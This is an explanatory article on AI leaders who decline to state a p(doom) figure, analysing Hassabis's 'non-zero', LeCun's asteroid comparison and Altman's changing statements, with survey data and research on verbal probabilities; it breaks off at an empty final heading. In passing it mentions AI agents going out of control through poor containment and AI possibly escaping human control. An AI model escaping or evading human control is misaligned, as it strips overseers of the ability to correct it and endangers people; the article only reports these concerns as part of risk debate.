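# AI leaders and researchers who refuse to give a p(doom) number

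## What the p(doom) question asks and the ways people decline it

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(X) means the probability of event X. AI researchers use the figure with one another as shorthand for how worried they are, and interviewers ask for it. Published lists of answers range from zero to above 99%, but some of the best-known people in the field decline to give a number.

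The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the long-term risks of AI. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated "p(doom)", and suggested that frightening people might simply be good marketing. The term stayed mostly within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. In October 2026 the columnist Tim Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. The month before, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

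### Which doom, by when, and on what conditions

"What is your p(doom)?" can refer to several different events. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several readings. AI might kill everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. Everyone might die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across the board, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, a system far beyond that. King thinks there are about ten more readings, and that their probabilities could differ wildly.

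People disagree about which outcomes count as "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A commenter on King's essay illustrated the confusion this can cause with an invented conversation. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI. Bob expects the same thing, but takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he gives 5%. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he puts it at 95% and considers it an acceptable consequence of building AI. Nobody could tell from their numbers that they both expect disempowerment but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

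A p(doom) figure also depends on its deadline. Hubinger's covers ten years, while the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to King, uses the term for AI killing everyone at any point in the indefinite future. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

Then there are the conditions. Some people quote a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe given that somebody builds superintelligence. Others fold in the chance that nobody does. If S is the event that somebody builds it within the period in question, the two are related like this:

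p(doom) = P(doom | S) × P(S) + P(doom | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if some event S happens and negligibly likely otherwise, and that S is 20% likely. Their overall figure is then 10%, and they could honestly answer either "50%" or "10%". Real answers differ in the same way. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming that superintelligence arrives. Bengio's 2023 figure of around 20% already included doubt about whether the technology would arrive, because one of its inputs was a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade.

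A person's p(doom) also depends, less obviously, on what they expect people to do about the danger. Someone might think catastrophe is unlikely under strict international regulation and likely without it, so any single number they give would partly reflect how likely they think such regulation is.

### A credence, not a frequency

An actuary can estimate a driver's chance of crashing next year by counting crashes among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. AI-caused extinction has no reference class. As Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, after Hubinger's post, nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one. So the number can only be a credence, a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* likewise says that a person who gives 20%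 does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of comparable cases. Nor does the person mean that there is a 20% chance that catastrophe is already inevitable.

Credences are still not arbitrary, because anyone can check them against outcomes. Over many forecasts, events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen about a fifth of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a research programme on such checks, and Harford sums up the method as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting doesn't help with extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock is involved, partly addresses this by also forecasting smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, which people could observe and which might be informative about larger ones.

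People who accept all this still draw opposite conclusions from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody knows an objective probability of doom, but still treats experts' subjective estimates as useful inputs to policy. Gold worries that journalists and other non-specialists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and take it for an expert measurement.

### The forms a reply can take

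A refusal is any reply that gives neither a single probability nor a numerical range. People who refuse differ considerably in how much they withhold.

A flat refusal offers nothing in place of a number, and anonymous surveys contain some refusals of this kind. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers two kinds of question about extinction. Its methods *FAQ* implies that 3% of participants did not answer any version of one kind and 5% did not answer any version of the other, though some of them had probably just abandoned the form.

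Other people object to the question itself. King avoids the term "p(doom)" and wants others to drop it, because it is ambiguous, fails to persuade outsiders and has come to signal group membership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, also opposes the term. LessWrong users debated his position in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

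A lower-bound answer gives only a level that the probability exceeds. The standard example is "non-zero", the reply associated with Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. It rules out only zero, so someone who believes the risk is one in a million can say it as truthfully as someone who expects the worst. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also a lower bound, but it counts as an answer because it gives a numerical range, from 10% to 100%, and many of Hubinger's colleagues would put their own estimates outside it.

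Some people answer with a verbal probability, which is a comparison or other phrase used instead of a number. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranks the two risks but leaves listeners to supply their own odds of nuclear war. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His answer is clearer about the outcome and timing than most numerical answers, but "meaningful" could cover 2% or 40%.

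Last, a decomposed answer replaces one overall probability with several, each for a defined outcome or condition. In 2023, Christiano gave separate probabilities for extinction, AI takeover and humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some way. This can tell a listener more than a single number would, so calling it a "refusal" is slightly unfair.

These labels describe particular replies rather than people. Christiano's replies fall under two of the forms, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at above 95% even though he objects to the term "p(doom)".

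Disliking the question does not make someone a refuser. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and told the BBC that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Yet Axios reports Hinton's own figure as 10% to 20%, and in the BBC interview Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable". In 2024 Hinton gave two figures, above 50% on personal judgement alone and 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of others. Hinton's complaints are a reason to put little weight on the number, but they don't withdraw it, and Hinton still clearly disagrees with anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% or 90%. Giving a very wide range is not a refusal either. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 10% to 90% in 2022 for AI takeover if transformative AI came very soon. Karnofsky meant this as a criticism of anyone confident enough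 to fall outside the range.

### Why a refusal attracts attention

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The obvious next question for them was how likely extinction is. Amodei has answered 10% to 25%, while a widely read online list has both Hassabis and Altman at ">0%".

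A person could sign the statement without having a number in mind, since it contains no probability. They could also sign it while thinking the risk quite small, because with some eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths in expectation. Signing commits a person to the view that the risk is large enough to matter, which is roughly what people usually mean when they call it "non-zero".

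People who decline to give a number also face pressure because ordinary AI researchers do give one when asked. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Each participant randomly received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

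| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

People usually quote the median of 5% and the mean of 14.4% from the 100-year version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. When the question had no deadline, the mean was 16.2%.

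Who chose to reply probably did not affect the result much. The invitation did not mention risk, and participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median. But the estimates are less reliable than they look. Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet it drew the higher median. Sampling noise may explain some of that. The format of a question can distort answers far more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 about human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% among those answering in percentages and about 750,000 times lower among those answering in the form "1 in X".

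Results also depend on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38% for AI causing extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. It attributes the gap largely to self-selection, changes in wording and the two years of AI progress in between.

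The AI Impacts figures are now three years old. The group ran its survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it said the results were still to come. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That finding concerns what researchers want done, so it can't replace the 2023 medians.

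Nearly all of the researchers who took part in the 2023 survey gave a number. But they answered anonymously, many of them for a payment of around $50, and none had to see their answer in a headline beside a company's name. AI Impacts calls the answers rough guesses. It defends collecting them by arguing that every decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on some guess about harms and benefits, stated or not. Laboratory heads make such decisions all the time, so their silence on the number bothers critics more than a professor's would.

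## "Non-zero" and other phrases used in place of a percentage

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis answered "non-zero" in at least three interviews between February 2024 and December 2025. A colleague at Google DeepMind gave nearly the same answer in August 2026. Yann LeCun has instead compared AI with other dangers, which is more informative.

### Google DeepMind's answers, 2024 to 2026

The earliest of the three interviews was *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI*, an episode of the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork* from 23 February 2024. The hosts began with Google's Gemini and Gemma models, and later asked about Google's decision to stop Gemini from generating images of people after criticism of its historical pictures. According to the episode's chapter list, they reached p(doom) after 38 minutes and spent about four and a half minutes on it.

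Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* partly paraphrases Hassabis's reply. Hassabis pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, took this as a sign that nobody knows, and called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the risk. He did know that the risk was "non-zero" and worth careful research before AGI was imminent. He wanted the world to prepare even if the risk was relatively small, but did not say what would count as small. He hoped to have a better answer in five years, which would be early 2029. Mowshowitz was disappointed that Hassabis would not say whether Hinton or LeCun had the better arguments, and doubted that he was being fully genuine. Mowshowitz based that doubt on Hassabis's record as a clear thinker, not on anything Hassabis has said elsewhere.

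In July 2025 Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), calling it a "ridiculous question". Fridman defined the term as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which would include a nuclear war unrelated to AI, but Hassabis answered about AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says that he has no number because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he doesn't know how other people get theirs. He went further than he had in 2024, calling the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found "pretty sobering". He said nobody knows what the technology will be able to do, how fast it will take off or how controllable it will be. With so much uncertainty and so much to gain or lose, he thought the only rational course was "cautious optimism", and that the risks probably needed ten times as much research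 effort as they were getting.

On 4 December 2025, Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed Hassabis at the company's AI+ SF Summit. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes his warning that cyberattacks on energy and water infrastructure were "probably almost already happening now", but does not mention p(doom). His reply about p(doom) appears in TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, where he again calls the risk "non-zero", dismisses precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", and adds that a non-zero risk demands "significant resources and attention". This wording is second-hand, though it fits what he said on *Hard Fork*.

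Hassabis told Allen that AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thought it could arrive in four years or sooner. Google DeepMind's answer about doom stayed much the same. In August its chief AI readiness officer, Lila Ibrahim, told Fortune "It's not zero", and said anything beyond that would be guessing. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and still thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss the subject. Ibrahim also would not endorse Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, saying nobody can really predict what the future will look like. Her refusal to give a number is more credible because she also turns down forecasts that would flatter her industry.

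### What "non-zero" and "non-negligible" commit a speaker to

"Non-zero" means only that the probability of doom is greater than 0. With eight billion people alive, a probability of one in a million gives an expected 8,000 deaths, while 90% gives 7.2 billion. Ibrahim's "not zero" covers both estimates, even though their expected death tolls differ by a factor of 900,000.

Ruling out zero is also a very weak claim. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, the new probability of a claim is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero can never rise. Someone who began at exactly 0% would have to stay there even after watching an AI seize control of a country. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice never to assign zero to anything logically possible. By that rule, everyone should call the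 risk of human extinction from AI "non-zero", along with the risk from asteroids and from many less plausible causes. The phrase separates Hassabis from the few people who answer "zero", but from hardly anybody else.

"Non-zero" also doesn't show whether the risk has changed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), thinks that lowering the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would be worth doing. A laboratory could lower the risk by that much, or raise it by ten times as much, and "non-zero" would still be true.

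Hassabis nevertheless concludes that a non-zero risk deserves significant resources. That doesn't follow from the word alone, because governments rightly spend nothing on countless non-zero risks. It does follow if he also believes the risk is worth reducing at any value he considers plausible. Gowers' example makes this belief reasonable, since even a tenth of a percentage point represents millions of expected deaths. The same reasoning can't settle whether to build the technology at all. "Cautious optimism" may be sensible at 1%, but few people would call it the only rational approach at 90%. So it's fair to infer that Hassabis thinks the risk is well below 90%, though he has never said so.

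A "non-negligible" risk is not only above zero but too high to reasonably ignore, and people have put that threshold in very different places. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero in practical life, because that was roughly the chance of a healthy 56-year-old man dying within the day, and such men did not worry about it. In the 1940s, the mathematician Émile Borel set the limit for an individual's decisions at one in a million. The limit should presumably be lower when everyone's life is at stake. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could sincerely call it non-negligible, because it would amount to about 8,000 expected deaths, which are worth preventing.

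Hassabis also said "probably". Suppose he took this literally, and meant that the true risk r is more likely than not to exceed some threshold t. His overall credence in doom is the average of r over everything he is unsure about, which mathematicians write as E[r]. Since r can't be negative,

E[r] ≥ t × P(r > t) > t/2

If Hassabis would neglect any risk below 1%, he is committed to an overall p(doom) above 0.5%. If his threshold is one in a million, he is committed only to a p(doom) above one in two million. He has therefore given a lower bound above zero, but listeners can't work out what it is without knowing his threshold. If he said "probably" only to soften the claim, even this interpretation is too literal.

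### LeCun's asteroid and his nuclear war

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI. His comparisons put an upper limit on the probability, whereas "non-zero" means only that it is above zero.

In April 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that LeCun put p(doom) at "<0.01%", or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* also lists the asteroid comparison under his name. The comparison gives an upper bound because the probability of such an impact is roughly known. Asteroids as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs, some 10 kilometres across, hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the same figure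 in *The Precipice* (2020) for an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

Over a century, the comparison implies a risk about a hundred times lower than the percentage printed beside it. The chance of such an impact reaches 0.01% only over about 10,000 years. TechRadar quotes him directly on neither the figure nor the comparison, and the percentage may be somebody's loose translation of the comparison. The difference would matter a good deal to anyone averaging LeCun's answer with other people's, though little to anyone deciding whether he is worried.

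His other comparison is much harder to turn into a number. According to Axios, LeCun says that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". No reference class exists for nuclear holocausts either, and the term could mean a war that kills a large part of humanity or one that kills everybody. In the forecasting tournament that covered extinction by AI, superforecasters and experts also estimated the risk from nuclear war. For a nuclear catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, superforecasters gave a median of 4% and experts 8%. For extinction through nuclear war, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. LeCun's upper bound could therefore be anywhere from well below 0.074% to well below 8%, and the latter would allow a p(doom) of 1%.

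LeCun's more recent remarks describe his attitude rather than the odds. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" because some high-school students who take them seriously become depressed. In October he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) applies "zero concerns" to extinction in its headline, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents went out of control. LeCun blames those on badly designed containment and calls them "totally preventable". A person may be unworried because they think a disaster is improbable in itself or because they trust engineers to prevent it. Going by the asteroid comparison, LeCun seems to think the overall probability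 is tiny in any case.

Taken literally, Hassabis's "non-zero" and LeCun's asteroid comparison don't conflict. If the chance of doom this century were one in ten million, both men would be right. Only Hassabis's "probably non-negligible" suggests that they disagree, and the size of the disagreement depends on what he considers negligible, which he hasn't said. LeCun regards every estimate as a wild guess but still says that some values are far too high.

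### What listeners hear

Hardly anyone would take "non-zero" to mean one in ten million, because listeners go beyond the literal meaning of words. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in the 1970s that they assume a speaker is being as informative as the conversation requires, and infer the rest from that. This can lead listeners to opposite conclusions about "non-zero". They may reason that a speaker who expected a 50% chance of extinction would have said something stronger, so the risk must be small. Or they may reason that the head of an AI company wouldn't bother to deny that the risk is zero unless it was substantial.

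News reports apply the phrase even more broadly. In September 2026 Axios wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The time frame matches Evan Hubinger's post, which had put the chance above 10%. A reader who knew the phrase from Hassabis could not have told that this warning was more specific.

Sherman Kent, a historian who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, ran into the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility". In a March 1951 estimate, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues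 had taken it to mean considerably lower odds.

Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the text what they had meant. Their answers ran from odds of 20 to 80 up to odds of 80 to 20. They had debated the wording without noticing that some of them thought an attack unlikely and others thought it very likely. This is a single anecdote about one phrase, and Kent was promoting a reform, but the people who misunderstood each other wrote such sentences for a living.

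In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the 1964 essay in which he tells this story, Kent proposed attaching numbers to a short list of terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

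Kent called everything between 0% and 100% on this scale "the general area of possibility". He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not give any odds, and never to qualify it with "serious" or "remote". By that standard, Hassabis's "non-zero" is correct but his "probably non-negligible" is not. Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the scheme. He called them "poets" and those who agreed with him "mathematicians".

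The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, adopted a scale of this kind. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In a study published in *Psychological Science* in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu, with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the IPCC had intended. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even among volunteers who could consult the IPCC's conversion table.

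Budescu and other colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numerical range beside the term in each sentence brought their answers closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was much the same in every language.

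None of this research tested "non-zero" or "non-negligible", so it can't show how people interpret Hassabis in particular. If anything, his listeners have less to go on than the IPCC's readers, who misread its terms despite having a published definition. The findings also suggest that sceptics could be misunderstood. If people read terms for low probabilities as closer to 50% than the speaker meant, an expert who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means one in a million may leave them thinking of something like 20%.

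Phrases can also influence people without changing the probability they have in mind. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told some participants that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping and told others that it was "quite uncertain" to help. People gave the two phrases similar numerical values, but were much more willing to recommend the treatment after reading "some possibility", which draws attention to the chance of success. "Non-zero" probably draws attention to the chance of doom in the same way. LeCun could say "almost certainly not" about the same tiny probability and leave a very different impression.

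### Whether such phrases are better than a number

Ibrahim defends "not zero" on the grounds that it contains everything she knows and no more. This is a respectable reason, provided she really has no view about whether 0.01% is more plausible than 50%. A number can also mislead people about where it came from, whereas people are unlikely to mistake "non-zero" for the output of a model. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains, much as Gold does, that Hubinger's "10%" sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim.

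The main objection to such phrases is that they can't be checked. Forecasters commonly score a prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. "Non-zero" gives no probability to put into the formula, and no outcome could show it to be wrong. This matters less for extinction, since nobody could score a numerical forecast of it either. But people can compare numbers long before any outcome is known. If Hassabis had said "about 5%" in 2024 and "about 10%" in 2025, the public would have learned that someone with an inside view had become more worried. His change from "non-zero" to "probably non-negligible" may also reflect greater worry, or he may only have chosen different words.

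In 1990, the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described a "preference paradox" in which people tend to prefer words when they express a probability to others, but numbers when they have to act on someone else's estimate. Choosing words over a number does not by itself suggest bad faith, because people do the same when they discuss basketball games.

Hassabis's worry about false precision applies much less to a rough bound than to a figure such as 7%. If he said "non-negligible, by which I mean above 1%", he would be claiming very little more than he already does, and he would be using the combination of words and numbers that worked best in Budescu's experiments. LeCun's asteroid comparison already comes close to this, since anyone can look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

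## How Sam Altman's answers changed from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave no percentage of his own in any of the interviews discussed here, but how serious he made the risk sound went up and down. He sounded bleakest in early 2023. In July 2026 he called the odds "very low", but six weeks later he told Fortune that nobody should accept a 10% risk of extinction.

### From "lights out" to "big enough to take seriously"

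In January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman for StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital, and asked for his best and worst cases for AI. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, quotes his reply that the bad case is "lights-out for all of us", which he thought it important to say. He added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. His "lights out" answer described how bad things could get, as Loizos had asked, though people still quote it as though it were a forecast.

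Altman came closer to giving a probability in March 2023, when the podcaster Lex Fridman raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Altman said there was "some chance of that" and that it was important to acknowledge it. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In June, Shin reports, he told an Economic Times event that he lost sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT might already have been "really bad".

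In 2015, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark is poor evidence of what he believed even then. Shin thinks he was at least partly joking, and Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* objects that the quotation now circulates without its context. Read literally, the remark puts p(doom) above 50%, which would make every later answer a dramatic retreat.

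By 2025 he was putting more stress on uncertainty. "No one knows what happens next", he told the comedian Theo Von that July, a line quoted in the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (2025). In October Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, interviewed him about the promises and perils of AI for *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the first episode of Döpfner's podcast MD MEETS. Altman reportedly called the risk "big enough to take seriously". That wording is second-hand and so weak evidence, though it would fit his signature on the 2023 statement. The same month he spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen in front of a conference audience. According to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose,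 a comparison that doesn't give the odds of either.

### "Very low", and a complaint about 25%

On 30 July 2026 Charlie Cotton, a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ, asked Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman was on Capitol Hill to meet lawmakers and Trump administration officials. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said the odds were "very low" but would not give a number or a range. When Cotton persisted, Altman said that anyone who could put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he was at statistics or predicting the future.

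TMZ paraphrased this as AI "probably won't kill us all", which is much weaker than what Altman said. "Probably won't" is true of any probability below one half, including 40%, which nobody would call very low. Altman still refused to give a number, but his actual words are more informative than Demis Hassabis's "non-zero" because they put some upper limit on the risk.

Altman apparently worried more that week about who would control AI than about extinction. Four days earlier, the YouTube channel Relentless had released an interview with him. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese digest of the conversation, lists "AI authoritarianism" as the biggest current risk in his view, meaning a small group of people or companies trying to control AI. He also argued that trading freedom for safety had always been a net loss in the long run.

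Both themes came up again on 23 August, when the podcaster David Senra released *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reports that they discussed the public's mistrust of AI, some of which Altman blamed on his own field. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him complaining that many people who build AI say there is a "25% chance we're going to destroy the world", then say they will race ahead anyway because otherwise the bad guys will get there first. He thought the industry had explained neither the benefits nor how it could reduce the dangers.

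Altman did not name anyone, but Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* says many people took the remarks as a dig at rivals such as Anthropic. The 25% figure is the top of the range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given. Altman also parodied the industry's tone with the line "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts".

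In the quoted passage, Altman does not say the 25% figure is wrong. He could have been objecting to the fear it causes, or to people who believe it and keep building AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in the same interview he worried about AI escaping human control. He also worried that people preoccupied with this would decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and so hand control of AI to a few.

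### The Fortune interview of September 2026

Altman sounded graver in early September, when he told Mike Allen and Maria Curi of Axios at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he also said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on safety would probably determine how fast models were released from then on. But he did not want to "go too doomer", and thought that things had gone better so far than people had expected. On stage he described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists", who avoid both blind optimism and doomerism.

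The following week the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger published the estimate of more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people panicked online as millions learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, had arranged weeks earlier to interview Altman, and they talked for an hour at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 11 September.

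Shontell asked Altman whether the chance of extinction was 10%. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), he replied that he didn't know how anyone could arrive at such a figure. But in Shontell's *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026), he "flatly" calls a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable. He said nobody should take such risks, and that OpenAI had not and would not.

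Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, whereas Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, described the prediction behind the panic as a chance above 10% by 2030. A 10% chance within about four years is considerably more alarming than the same chance within ten. Someone could reject the shorter-term prediction and accept the longer-term one, so Altman's reply doesn't necessarily put him at odds with Hubinger.

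Altman was more forthcoming about the danger in general. At the start of the transcript in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he described "great potential and real risk" and said he was mostly grateful that more people were grappling with the subject. He also thought that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that he also acknowledged AI could escape human control.

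### Whether the replies fit together

| Date | Reply | What it implies about his p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The bad case is "lights-out for all of us" | Above zero |
| March 2023 | There is "some chance" of AI killing everyone | Above zero |
| October 2025 | The risk is "big enough to take seriously" (second-hand) | Above whatever level he would ignore |
| July 2026 | The odds are "very low" | Far below 50% |
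| August 2026 | People who talk of a 25% chance frighten the public | Nothing definite |
| September 2026 | A 10% risk by 2030 would be unacceptable | Nothing directly |

These replies are consistent with one another, except for the 2015 joke if read literally. Someone who put the risk at 1%, or even 0.1%, could have given all the others sincerely, because such a probability is very low but still well worth taking seriously when everyone's life is at stake.

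The September answer is the easiest to misread. Calling a 10% risk unacceptable sets a limit on how much danger people should tolerate, without estimating the actual danger. Most airline passengers would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but they board actual flights because they believe the chance is tiny.

Altman says that a 10% risk is unacceptable and that OpenAI has never taken such a risk, which implies he believes the risk from OpenAI's own work so far has been below 10%. His overall p(doom) could still be higher, because another company might cause the catastrophe. But that belief is hard to reconcile with his statement that he doesn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, since he would need some idea of the odds to say they are under 10%.

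On a charitable reading, the two are compatible. He might be unable to choose between 0.1% and 3% while being confident that 10% is too high. His "very low" in July fits this reading. But then he could have answered "under 10%", at least for OpenAI's part of the risk, because his stated reason applies only to exact figures and Cotton had been willing to accept a range.

Altman also said in the Fortune interview that no gamble with humanity is OK (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Taken literally, this rules out a 1% risk as well as a 10% one, and a company whose chief executive thinks AI could escape human control would have to stop building it. He presumably meant something looser, and he did say he would stand up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Neither remark specifies the level of risk, somewhere between 0% and 10%, at which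 he would do so.

### Evidence, audience or business

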